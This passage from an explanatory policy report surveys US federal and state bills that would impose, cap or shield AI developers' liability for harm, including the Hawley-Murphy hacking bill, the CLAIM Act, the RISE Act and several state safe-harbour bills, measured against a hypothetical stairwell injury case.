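Hawley also has a newer bill with Senator Chris Murphy that covers only hacking. He planned to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Stanciuc describes the test for developers as whether they put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Victims could prove a failure to do that more easily than they could prove recklessness. The bill includes criminal and civil liability, and the senators had introduced it by 1 October (Graham (2026), *AI firms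 should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). It would not help the woman in the stairwell, because her case did not involve hacking.

Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make developers pay even if they had taken reasonable care. It is still a discussion draft, which Trahan released on 7 October. It concerns harm that AI agents cause, so it may not apply when an assistant only answers a question and the user does the damage. At the Senate hearing on hacking, the law professor Paul Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, Roll Call reports.

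Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, the Trump America AI Act, would allow claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty. She had not formally introduced it when Barnes & Thornburg described it in March. Blackburn's office says the draft would leave generally applicable law in place, so a victim could presumably still bring an ordinary state negligence claim.

In the stalled Senate talks on catastrophic risk, negotiators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). Such a duty might prevent some injuries, but victims would get no money from it unless the law also let them sue.

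### Bills that would cap or shield liability

The RISE Act, another U.S. Senate bill, would protect developers from some lawsuits when a professional such as a doctor uses AI to serve a client. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it in June 2025, and it doesn't appear to have received a vote. The developer would have to publish information about its model and would remain liable for fraud and knowing misrepresentation. If a doctor relied on a wrong answer, the patient would have to seek compensation from the doctor, who usually has malpractice insurance. That is reasonable if the doctor could have spotted the error, but less so if most doctors would have missed it. The bill would not affect either version of the invented case, because no professional was involved.

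A House draft bill from June could indirectly shield developers. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The woman's ordinary claim would probably survive because a general negligence rule doesn't target AI development, but the bill might block a new state law that made model developers strictly liable.

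Some states have considered safe harbours, which protect a company that follows certain rules. Illinois's Senate Bill 3444 would have protected developers of the most expensive models from liability for catastrophes, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion of property damage. A developer would have qualified if it had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. It does not appear to have passed, and it will lapse when the legislature's term ends in January 2027. The bill would not have affected the stairwell victim's claim, but it would have blocked claims over much larger disasters, in which the user is even less likely to be able to pay.

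California's Senate Bill 813 originally offered developers a defence against injury claims if an approved private body had certified their model. It stalled in committee in 2025. Certification could reward real precautions, but a certificate describes the model as it was when tested, and the defence might still apply after new misuse became known.

A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 includes a safe harbour. It protects a company if someone else used its system in a way the law prohibits, or if the company found its own violation and substantially followed a recognised risk-management framework. But only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so the safe harbour doesn't bar an injured person's ordinary negligence claim.

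*How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have also tried to write state chatbot safety rules that exempt some of their key products. Such an exemption can cost a victim money even though it doesn't give the company immunity. In many states, breaking a safety law is strong evidence of negligence, and a victim would lose that evidence if the law didn't cover the product that hurt her.

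The Future of Life Institute's model state bill would do nearly the opposite of a safe harbour. It would treat the most advanced models as products and their developers as manufacturers, except where a third party had substantially altered the model. It would also authorise joint and several liability among the parties in a model's "value chain", which would help a victim whose loss was partly the fault of an insolvent deployer. But it would guarantee the stairwell victim her full $2,000,000 only if the value chain included the man who released the gas, and a legislature that wanted that result would do better to provide for it explicitly.
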